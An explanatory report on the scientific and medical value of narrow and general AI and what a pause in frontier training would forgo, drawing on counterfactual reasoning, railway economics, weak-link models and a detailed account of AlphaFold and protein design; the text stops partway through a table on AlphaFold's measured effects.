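# Scientific and medical advances from narrow and general AI systems, and what a pause in frontier training would forgo

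## What narrow and general AI are, and how advances are graded here

Researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather, read medical scans, propose materials and medicines, and prove theorems. Some of the models they use are narrow, meaning that they learned from one kind of scientific data and do one kind of job. General models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, learned from many kinds of text and code and will attempt almost any task a user can describe. The distinction matters politically because some scientists, campaigners and politicians want to pause the training of more capable general models. US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress in late 2026 to pause advanced AI development, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Supporters of a pause often add that most of what AI does for science and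 medicine would continue during one.

People who want to advance narrow AI while slowing general AI usually cite AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind that predicts protein shapes. Guy Raveh made this argument in a February 2026 comment under Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He wrote that most scientific advances so far seem to have come from biological applications like AlphaFold, while most of the trouble comes from language models, so society could in theory speed up the first and slow down the second. Barnett, who favours faster development, disagreed. He expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general systems that can take over the work of human employees, because medicine needs much more than discoveries. He argues that a larger research budget in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals,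 because the scanners also needed large plants for liquefying helium, which research alone would not have built. He adds that general systems are risky for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger and keep all of the benefit.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, for stopping short of AI that replaces humans, but he grants that cures would then take longer, which he calls "a real cost". Emma Pierson, an AI researcher at Berkeley who would accept slower progress, argues in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026) that scientists have yet to make full use of the systems they already have. She cites AlphaFold as an example but concedes that it has not yet transformed drug development. Opponents of a pause also cite AlphaFold. In *What Really Needs a Pause*, the blogger akmaier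 faults the campaign group PauseAI for passing over such achievements. That may be a fair complaint about tone, but it is a weak argument against a pause, because AlphaFold is not the sort of model that PauseAI wants to stop.

A frontier training pause is a temporary halt to training general AI models more capable than today's. Existing models, including general ones, stay in use. Proposals differ in their details, but the one in PauseAI's *FAQ* fits this outline because it would leave almost all current AI legal. The choice is therefore between having narrow systems and today's general models, and having those plus whatever the next training runs would produce. Barnett's claim is about the second case, and the record of past discoveries cannot fully settle it.

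### Training, parameters and compute

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. *Training* is the process of setting them. For example, developers can train a model to predict river flow using CAMELS, a standard hydrology dataset that covers the terrain, climate, soil and streamflow of 671 US river basins. The developer's program gives the model the rainfall and terrain of one basin, compares the predicted flow with the flow that gauges recorded, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After very many such steps, the model can predict flows for days that were not in its training data. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), models trained this way across hundreds of basins have consistently outperformed older models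 that compute flow from physical processes.

In the river case, the developer started with a task and expressed it as pairs of inputs and correct answers, which *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats as the mark of task-specific AI. Developers of general models start without a particular task and train the model to predict the next piece of text across billions of documents. This is called *self-supervision*, because the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label anything. Developers can then *fine-tune* the model with a second, much shorter round of training on examples of the work they want. Each narrow tool has to earn back the cost of building it, so only organisations with money and a well-defined problem can afford one. With a general model, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) points out,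 the limit on new uses is what people can express in ordinary language.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication. For most large models a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of items of data, such as word fragments, that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the operations per parameter for each item, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. The rule puts its training at about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would take about seventy years, so developers run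 many chips at once.

People who design pauses like to use compute as a measure because a regulator can know it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, written in defence of a well-known call for a pause, describes compute as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. That seems broadly right for general models, but compute is a much less reliable guide to scientific value. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion, and that a protein model with 111 million parameters beat the previous leaders on a standard benchmark. Size is only part of compute, but small models usually need less of it. The physics model GPhyT is a case on the other side. It learned from 1.8 terabytes of varied simulations, did up to 29 times better than specialised models, and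 handled problems outside its training data.

Running a finished model, which engineers call *inference*, also takes compute, but a training pause would not restrict it. Some people who reject a pause still want to shift compute toward inference. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, cites an estimate that frontier developers spend less than 40 percent of their compute on inference. It proposes that they commit at least 75 percent to serving businesses, researchers and the public, which would leave at most a quarter for training.

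### Four kinds of system

Four kinds of model come up throughout the fields of science that follow.

- A *narrow system* has learned from one kind of data for one family of tasks. AlphaFold is an example.
- A *scientific foundation model* is a large model that developers train on the data of one science so that researchers can reuse it for many tasks within that science. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned from the DNA of all domains of life, and biologists can use it both to make predictions about genomes and to generate new sequences.
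- An *adapted general model* is a general language model with further training on the data of one field. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two partners made ChemDFM by taking Llama, Meta's openly available language model, and training it on 34 billion word fragments of chemistry and 2.7 million worked instructions.
- A *general language model* has learned from text, code and other data from all fields, and can attempt almost any task put to it in words. The models behind ChatGPT belong here.

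An *agent* is a general language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out using software, databases or laboratory equipment. In ChemAgents, a system from the University of Science and Technology of China and others, a version of Llama controls a robotic platform that makes chemicals and improves the recipes.

Stanford HAI finds that most scientific models come from universities and government laboratories, while companies dominate general models. The exception is weather and climate, where industry leads on foundation models. If the rules of a pause in frontier training distinguished scientific models from general ones, the pause would therefore mainly affect a handful of companies and leave most builders of scientific models free to continue.

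### Where the line blurs

That proviso is harder to meet than it looks, because "narrow" can refer to the data a model learned from, the range of tasks it can do, or the use people put it to, and a system is often narrow in one sense but general in another. Evo 2 learned only from DNA, yet it can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. PhysiX, a physics simulator from the University of California, Los Angeles, has one job but draws on what it learned from ordinary videos. Llama is general in its data and abilities, but ChemAgents uses it only to run a chemistry laboratory.

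*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) prefers to judge a system's generality by how many tasks outside users can ask of it, rather than by how many purposes it serves. Counting purposes, it notes, would make basic encryption software highly general, because almost everything uses it, although it does only one thing. A system that is specialised by the paper's measure may still be very complex inside, much as a company with a single product still needs accountants and a sales department. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Its definition, quoted in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), says that a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. How wide that range must be is a matter of judgement, and a scientific foundation model could be classed as either narrow or general.

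It makes sense to separate narrow from general AI by how a system was trained, because a pause would stop training. A general model used for one narrow job still counts as general, since it would not exist without a general training run. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* also classifies models as general after developers fine-tune them for a single task. Adapted general models still deserve their own category, because during a pause chemists could keep adapting today's general models but would get no better ones.

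Supporters of a pause often have another boundary in mind. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports a talk that year in which the physicist Max Tegmark recommended "tool AI" for curing diseases and addressing climate change, and argued against building AI that can do virtually everything better than people can. Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* uses "tool AI" to cover more than narrow systems. The essay sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability, and would prohibit only those that are high on all three. General systems at human level count as tools, and so do systems that passively answer questions. Aguirre concludes that humanity may lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there, but his tools include language models like those already in use, so the success and limits of AlphaFold alone are weak evidence for or against his conclusion.

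Narrow AI systems are not necessarily safe. In an earlier forum discussion under *The costs of caution*, one commenter agreed that slowing language models need not slow the rest of AI, while another warned that a model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would already threaten civilisation. Restricting such a model on safety grounds would be a separate policy from a pause in frontier training, with its own costs to medicine.

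### Three roles in science

Stanford HAI divides AI's work in science into three roles. The first is finding patterns in scientific data and making predictions from them, which researchers have used AI to do for decades and now do routinely. The second is helping scientists search the literature, design experiments and analyse results, a use that expanded considerably in 2025. The third is making discoveries with limited human guidance, where Stanford HAI judges progress to be at an early stage.

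These roles correspond only loosely to kinds of model. Narrow systems and scientific foundation models do most of the prediction, general and adapted language models do most of the assisting, and attempts at autonomous discovery usually involve agents. But Stanford HAI's leading example of the newer roles, alongside a hypothesis-generating agent from Google, is Aardvark Weather, which replaced the whole chain of conventional forecasting with one model. Aardvark learned from weather data and produces weather forecasts, so it is a narrow system by any ordinary standard. Petr Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a philosopher's survey of AI in research, also sorts systems by role, into specialised tools, assistants, agents and robotic laboratories, and says that the categories overlap. Judging a pause requires knowing what kind of training run the work depended on, and a system's role does not show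 that.

### Four grades of evidence

This report also gives each advance one of four grades, based on whether it is real and how far anyone has shown it to work. A hypothetical example is a model that uses maps of soil and rock to predict which village wells contain arsenic.

1. *Test score.* The developers keep 1,000 wells out of the training data, 100 of them contaminated, and the model correctly flags 90 of the 100.
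2. *Independent confirmation.* A laboratory with no stake in the model samples 300 wells in another country and finds the predictions about as accurate there.
3. *Routine use.* A water authority consults the model every month to decide where to send its inspectors.
4. *Measured benefit to people.* The authority introduces the model in half of its districts, chosen by lot, and a year later the residents have less arsenic in their bodies than people in the other half.

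The hypothetical model could fail at any step. It might have learned patterns specific to one country's records and not work in other countries. Inspectors might adopt it but still visit the same wells as before. Villagers might learn that their well is poisoned but have no other well to use. The grades also need to be adjusted somewhat for each field. In mathematics, for example, a result can earn the second grade without a laboratory if an *automatic checker*, a program that verifies proofs line by line, confirms it.

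Test scores deserve the lowest grade partly because success on one test carries over poorly to another. The best models in Stanford HAI's survey outscored human chemists on a set of more than 2,700 questions, but frontier models scored below 20 percent at reproducing whole astrophysics papers. Low scores also go out of date quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, early results in 2025 were often under 10 percent, and Jedlička records that models such as GPT-5.5 later passed 40 percent. Laboratory work and clinical trials move much more slowly. Stanford HAI describes a persistent gap between what AI can propose and what scientists have the resources to test, and its list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries was still short when the survey appeared.

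Each section on a field of science ends by naming the kind of system responsible and the grade its advances have reached. A high grade means that an advance works, but people might have achieved it by other means.

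## How to estimate what an AI system added to science

The *counterfactual contribution* of an AI system is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. One curve shows the benefit in each year with the system and another shows the benefit in each year without it. The contribution is the area between the two:

Contribution = sum over all years t of [B_with(t) − B_without(t)]

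B is the benefit, measured in whatever unit suits the field, such as lives saved or theorems proved. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same construction in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* to value changes in the whole future course of humanity.

Suppose a hypothetical tool yields 100 units of benefit a year from its launch in year 0. Without it, a rival would have appeared in year 1, yielded 60 units a year for three years, and reached 100 in year 4.

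| Year | With the tool | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 and later | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The tool therefore added 100 + 3 × 40 = 220 units. Crediting it with 100 units for every year people used it would give 1,000 units after a decade. The estimate depends heavily on the rival, the *substitute system*. If the rival had appeared only in year 5, at full strength, the same tool would have added 500 units.

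In this example the two curves meet again, but in some fields they might not. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* imagines moving all of civilisation forward by a year. This shifts the curve of people's quality of life a year to the left, and because the curve generally rises, life is better at almost every later date. A scientific tool could have a similar effect within its field if each result made the next one come sooner. But the essay warns that when only some areas advance, the others may hold them back, and then the gap closes.

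### Sharing the credit

Most scientific AI depends on several inputs. Suppose a model worth 100 units needs both a public database and a learning algorithm, and each is worthless without the other. Removing either one loses all 100 units, so by the counterfactual formula, each contributed 100. These contributions add up to 200, twice what the model is worth.

The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, avoids this double counting. It lets the contributors arrive in every possible order and averages what each one adds on arrival. If the database arrives first it adds nothing, and the algorithm then adds 100. If the algorithm arrives first, it adds nothing and the database adds 100. The two orders count equally:

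Database: ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50

Algorithm: ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50

With n contributors there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the general formula is

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

where v is the value that a group produces on its own. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people should use this measure in place of the counterfactual one. The shares always add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and nobody gains by arriving last. He also thinks it leads to better decisions. In one of his examples, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. Each donor is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units of the joint project, so both choose it, although the separate projects would have produced 20. Under the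 Shapley value the joint project earns each of them only 7.5, and both make the better choice.

That argument works while both donors are still deciding. Once one of them has paid into the joint project, the other can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere. If she counted only a Shapley credit of 7.5 for completing it, she would choose the 10 and add less. A careful user of the Shapley value would treat the first payment as settled, but would then get the same answer as the counterfactual method.

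A government considering a pause is in the position of the second donor. Scientists have already collected the data and published many of the algorithms, and a pause would leave both intact. To estimate what a pause would forgo, one should use the counterfactual formula, removing only the training runs the pause would stop and seeing what is lost. The Shapley value is better suited to assigning credit, for example when awarding a prize.

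A pause would also stop many training runs together. Sempere gives the example of ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, because the other nine would have gone ahead, yet a rule that stopped all ten would prevent the whole 10 million. Similarly, if five companies are each about to train a model that can prove some theorem, removing any one of them loses nothing, but a pause that stops all five may delay the theorem for as long as the pause lasts. Comparing one company's model with its competitors' can therefore greatly understate what a frontier training pause would forgo. The right comparison is with narrow systems and today's general models, because they would remain available.

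### Fogel's railways

The best-known estimate of this kind concerns American railroads. Historians had long called railroads decisive for American growth, partly because everyone used them. In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel pointed out that shippers would have switched even if railroads had been only slightly cheaper than the alternatives, in which case losing them would have cost very little.

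Fogel's measure was the *social saving*, the extra amount a society would have to spend to go on doing the same things if an innovation disappeared. Tim Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of the method, gives the formula:

Social saving = (P_old − P_new) × Q_new

P is the price per unit before and after the innovation, and Q_new is the quantity people use afterwards. If a million people each pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

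Fogel's results for 1890 show how much the estimate depends on which substitute is assumed. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the railways would have saved more than a third of national income. But much of the freight could have gone by water, and compared with canals, the saving on farm trade between regions was only about 1 percent. Fogel also used detailed terrain maps to work out where Americans would have found it worthwhile to dig another 5,000 miles of canals. For all freight, excluding passengers, he put the social saving at no more than 4.7 percent of gross national product. In a similar study, Albert Fishlow found that the main trunk lines accounted for only 8 percent of the total saving, because they mostly ran where canals already did. Similarly, an AI model that thousands of scientists use every day may have added less than an obscure one that does something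 no other method can.

The main objection to Fogel is that he counted only the savings to the railways' direct users. Paul David, another economic historian, argued that cheap transport let other industries grow and cut their own costs, and that the full benefit might be ten times as large. Leunig accepts the principle but criticizes David for naming no such industries. His own example is the mail-order company Sears, which needed fast and reliable delivery that canals could not provide. The objection seems at least as strong for science, because a result in one field can start research in another, and an estimate based on the first users' savings will omit the value of that later research.

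The social saving can also be much too high, because it assumes that people would have bought the same quantity at the old price. The economic historians Boyd and Walton found that a more realistic assumption cut the estimated gain from passenger railways by 45 percent. The error grows with the fall in price, so it is serious for AI. Anyone who multiplies the number of a model's predictions by the cost of an experiment is making it. Suppose that a laboratory measurement costs $1,000, a model predicts the result for $1, and scientists request a million predictions. The social saving is $999 million. But if demand falls in proportion as the price rises, scientists would have ordered only 1,000 measurements at the old price. Economists prefer to measure *consumer surplus*, the gap between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. By that measure, the gain from the model is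 about $7 million.

Fogel also had to guess how canals would have developed without railways. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux* reports that Thomas Holmes, an economist at the University of Minnesota, challenged Fogel's assumption that competition would have governed prices and productivity in water transport. An estimate for an AI system needs a similar guess about how much older methods would have gone on improving if scientists had still depended on them.

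### Simultaneous discovery

The history of science suggests that if one person hadn't made a discovery, someone else often would have soon after. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Sempere points out that either would have done so without the other, which makes each man's counterfactual contribution zero. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived separately at natural selection, and colleagues presented their papers at the same meeting in 1858. Once the necessary knowledge exists, several people may be close to the same result, and the first to reach it contributes only the time saved.

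Zero is a slight underestimate of the first discoverer's contribution, since a rival who would have arrived two years later still leaves two years of benefit. Famous pairs of discoverers are also a biased sample, because they exclude discoveries that only one person was close to making. They therefore cannot show how much later a typical discovery would have been made without its discoverer.

How much a pause would forgo depends partly on what methods rivals were using. If two AI companies solve the same problem in the same month with new general models, that is poor evidence that anyone would have solved it during a pause, because the pause would have kept both companies from training those models. A university group that was close to the answer with older methods is much better evidence.

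### Weak links

Even a tool with no substitute may add little if it speeds up one step of research and the other steps stay slow. For example, a team might spend four months designing an enzyme and eight months making and testing it in the laboratory. A model that does the design in an afternoon would cut the project from twelve months to about eight, so the team could finish 1.5 times as many projects. A model a thousand times faster would make almost no further difference.

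The team can do better by moving the money it saves on design to the laboratory. If design took a third of the budget, laboratory spending rises by half. If laboratory work speeds up in proportion, it takes five and a third months instead of eight, and the team completes 2.25 times as many projects as before. More money does not speed up some steps this way, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients for years.

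Economists call the slow steps *weak links*. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks, all of them essential:

Y = [sum over tasks i of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Y is total output and Y_i is the output of task i. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, total output can never exceed that of the scarcest task, even if every other task has infinite output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, total output rises by a factor of

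(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Infinite productivity in all the cognitive work that people could do from a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50 percent. This second gain is very sensitive to σ. At 0.3, the value they prefer, it is just under a fifth, while at 0.75 output more than triples.

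Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same idea to research, with the equivalent of σ = 0.5. Machines and other non-labour inputs make up about a third of research spending. If all of these inputs became infinitely productive, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25, as in the enzyme example. But AI cannot replace buildings or particle accelerators, and if it handles only half of that third, the factor falls to 1.44. The gains become large only when AI also takes over the work of human researchers. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of researchers' tasks would make progress at most 4 times faster, and automating 90 percent would make it at most 225 times faster.

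Both sides of the debate about a pause can use these figures. A narrow system usually improves one step, so the model supports Barnett's view that narrow tools alone will not transform medicine. But a new general AI system that automates a few more tasks also adds little while people still do most tasks, so a short pause would forgo little unless research were close to full automation. Benjamin Jones expects the gains to vary by field, with much larger ones possible in pure mathematics or software than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work.

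In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat weak links as less restrictive. They divide research into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing a test and carrying it out. They then multiply the productivity of the four stages together. A poor result at any stage still lowers the total, but doubling productivity at one stage doubles the total however slow the others are. This assumption is much more generous to a tool such as AlphaFold, which they present as the main proof that AI can help with design. It seems reasonable when a stage is measured by its success rate, since a team whose designs work twice as often should get twice as many results from the same number of tests. It is less reasonable when stages are measured by how long they take, as in the enzyme project.

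The dispute is also about timing. In the fastest scenario of Jones and Tonetti's model, economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner than they assume.

One of Jones and Tonetti's results suggests that a long halt could greatly reduce productivity growth. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, or 57 percent with a lower value of σ. The estimate is rough, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when. It also covers 73 years, and the loss builds up over time, so it is a poor guide to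 a pause of two or three years. A pause would also be milder than a freeze on automation, because people could keep finding new uses for existing general models.

Charles Jones (2026) adds a point in favour of caution in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because someone who uses AI to break a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

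### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe how science would have progressed without the system, so researchers have to estimate it from people who did not use it. The simplest method compares laboratories that use a tool with similar ones that do not. Its weakness is *selection*, since better laboratories may adopt the tool first. Suppose users publish 12 papers a year and non-users publish 8. If users already published 11 a year before the tool existed, and non-users 8, the tool probably explains only one of the four extra papers. Researchers try to correct for selection by matching each user with a non-user of similar size, field and past output, but they cannot match laboratories on things they do not observe, such as the arrival of an unusually ambitious student. Studies of AlphaFold's effect on biology face this problem.

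In a *natural experiment*, access to an AI tool depends on something the laboratories did not choose. For example, a company might release a tool in one country a year earlier than in a neighbouring one for legal reasons, and researchers could compare how output changed in each. This removes much of the selection bias, but if the first country also raised its research budget that year, the estimate of the tool's effect will include the effect of the extra money. The result also may not apply to laboratories elsewhere.

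In a *randomised trial*, researchers give the tool to some scientists at random and withhold it from others, which deals with both problems better than any other method. But trials are usually short, and they measure what researchers can count in that time, such as how fast scientists write code over a month. Scientists who code faster may or may not discover more over ten years.

Competition between scientists can distort the estimates from all three methods. Suppose that ten discoveries are within reach and that, without the tool, two groups of laboratories would make five each. If one group gets the tool, it works faster and makes eight, leaving two for the other. The users appear four times as productive, but science as a whole makes the same ten discoveries and gains only some time.

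Engineers can avoid comparing people by removing the AI component from a research system and running the rest, a test they call *ablation*. The test is quick and inexpensive, and it shows whether the component contributes anything, which is useful when a system combines several models. But it tends to exaggerate the contribution, because without the component, researchers would have used something else. Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 problems with a model and 10 without it. The model seems to have added 70, but if the team would otherwise have used an older program and solved 65, it added only 15. To estimate what a pause would forgo, engineers should replace the model with the best one that would still be in use during the pause.

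## Protein structure prediction and protein design

A protein is a chain of typically several hundred small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape matters because proteins work mostly by fitting against other molecules. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called a protease to copy itself. Biologists published the enzyme's structure in 1989, and chemists used it to design drugs that fit into the enzyme and block it. US regulators approved the first of these, saquinavir, in 1995.

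Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, in an order that DNA specifies, so researchers can work out a protein's sequence cheaply by reading DNA. Finding its shape is much harder. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that solving a single structure takes months to years and costs $100,000 or more. About three quarters of recent structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it, and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Most attempts fail. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that a US programme to solve structures in bulk from 2000 to 2017 finished fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it selected. Databases now contain the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but experimenters have solved the structures of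 fewer than one in a thousand.

A computer cannot feasibly find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking them all at ten trillion per second would take about 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds).

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in late 2020, learned from examples to predict protein structures. Most of what it uses to work out a new protein's structure comes from evolution. It doesn't try every shape or simulate the physics of folding, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that it doesn't derive structures from any explicit theory.

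Suppose the 12th and 87th amino acids in a protein chain touch when the chain folds, and in most species the 12th is large and the 87th small. If a mutation replaces the 12th with a smaller amino acid, it leaves a gap, and the protein will probably work better if a larger amino acid at the 87th position fills it. Across thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even though they are far apart on the chain. AlphaFold 2 uses many such correlations at once to predict a protein's structure.

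1. *Finding relatives.* The program takes a protein's sequence, searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms, and lines them up in rows, so that each column shows one position in the chain. It can also look up solved structures of related proteins, but it does nearly as well without them.
2. *Setting up two tables.* One table describes every amino acid in every row of the alignment. The other has an entry for each pair of positions in the target protein, so a chain of 300 amino acids needs 300 × 300 = 90,000 entries. These come to represent how the two positions sit relative to each other.
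3. *Exchanging information.* The tables pass through 48 blocks of a neural network. In each block, columns that change together alter the entries for that pair, and the pair entries in turn affect how the network reads the alignment. The network also compares pairs in threes. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 6 units from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart.
4. *Building the shape.* A second network treats each amino acid as a loose rigid piece. It starts with all the pieces at the same point, then moves and turns them until they form a folded chain, and adds the positions of the remaining atoms.
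5. *Repeating and scoring.* The program feeds its answer back in and runs again, normally three more times. It then gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well that part of the prediction would match an experiment.

DeepMind trained the networks on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures solved by experiment. It also trained them on some of AlphaFold 2's confident predictions for proteins whose structures had not been solved.

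### The CASP14 result and the public database

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction programs every two years on proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet released. The main score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

The CASP accuracy score averages the percentages of amino acids that a program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent would score about 84. Until 2016, the winning team's average rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020. The assessors had long treated 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. The organisers held the answers, so the results count as independent confirmation.

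In July 2021, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 and about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later, the free database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein then known. DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, and David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins.

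Pricing 200 million structures at $100,000 each gives a social saving of $20 trillion, which is far too high because nobody would have paid that much for most of them.

### What AlphaFold 2 does badly

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones and found that roughly 10 percent of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were meaningfully out of place, according to Hill and Stein. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the comparison, describes the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experiments to confirm the details. A chemist trying to fit a drug into a small pocket in a protein may need those details.

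AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts one shape per protein, although many proteins move as they work or change shape when they bind to something. It struggles with *metamorphic* proteins, which switch between distinct folds. *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025) attributes this partly to the model's training data, which paired each sequence with one structure. Biologists have found fewer than 100 metamorphic proteins, so there are few examples to learn from.

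Mutations are difficult for a related reason. Changing one amino acid in 300 barely alters the alignment, so the program tends to return almost the same shape even if the real protein would unfold. Doctors therefore can't use the predicted shape alone to tell whether a patient's mutation is harmful. DeepMind built a separate model, AlphaMissense, to estimate that.

Some stretches of protein, called *disordered regions*, have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 draws these as loose ribbons with low confidence scores. The ribbon's shape means little, but the low score is a useful sign of disorder. Predictions are also weaker for kinds of structure missing from the archive, and *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) concludes that experimenters must keep supplying new examples.

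AIhub's *Towards experiment guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes how researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and their partners used experimental data to guide AlphaFold's predictions. The team published the work in *Nature Biotechnology* and hopes eventually to model how a protein's shape changes over thousandths of a second.

### Successors and designed proteins

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and metal ions. This is closer to what biologists usually want to know, since proteins rarely act alone. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and removes the randomness step by step, a method called *diffusion*, rather than moving rigid pieces. A diffusion model can produce an ordered structure for a region that has none. The developers reduced this problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions, which show such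 regions as loose ribbons, to the training data. AlphaFold 3 can show how a protein's shape changes when it binds a partner, but predicting the shapes a protein takes by itself remains an open problem.

DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website with limits on its use, and released the code for academic use about six months later, after scientists complained. OpenFold, a project led from Columbia University, had already reproduced AlphaFold 2 in a form that others could retrain. In 2024, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, both of which work much like AlphaFold 3. Companies may use Boltz-1 freely. Boltz-2, released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein.

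Other models, called *protein language models*, don't need the alignment. They train by filling in hidden amino acids in hundreds of millions of sequences, and learn a good deal about structure in the process. Meta used one to predict more than 600 million structures, mostly for proteins of microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Meta's model is faster than AlphaFold 2 but generally less accurate.

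Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction: it starts from a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that will produce it. A common procedure uses three narrow models in turn. RFdiffusion, from Baker's laboratory, generates a backbone, such as one that would bind to a chosen part of a virus. ProteinMPNN, from the same laboratory, proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into that backbone. AlphaFold 2 then predicts the shape of each sequence, and the designers discard those that don't match the backbone. When Baker's team used RFdiffusion to design proteins that would each bind to one of five targets, about one design in five worked in the laboratory, a far higher rate than with older methods.

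ESM3, a protein language model from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with sequence, structure and function together. It produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the nearest known one. Its developers estimated that evolution would have needed more than 500 million years to produce that much difference. This estimate measures how unusual the protein is but is little guide to its value, since biologists already had plenty of fluorescent proteins. Some companies are using design models to make medicines, where a new protein could matter much more.

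### Did biologists solve more structures?

Two studies of AlphaFold 2's effect on experimental biology seem to contradict each other. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (2025), David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, with support from Google DeepMind, found large gains among AlphaFold 2 users. They counted researchers as users from the first time they cited AlphaFold 2, matched them with non-users of similar location, discipline and publication record, and compared how each group's output changed.

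| Increase among users, relative to similar non-users | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures deposited in the PDB | 45.3% | 26.8% |
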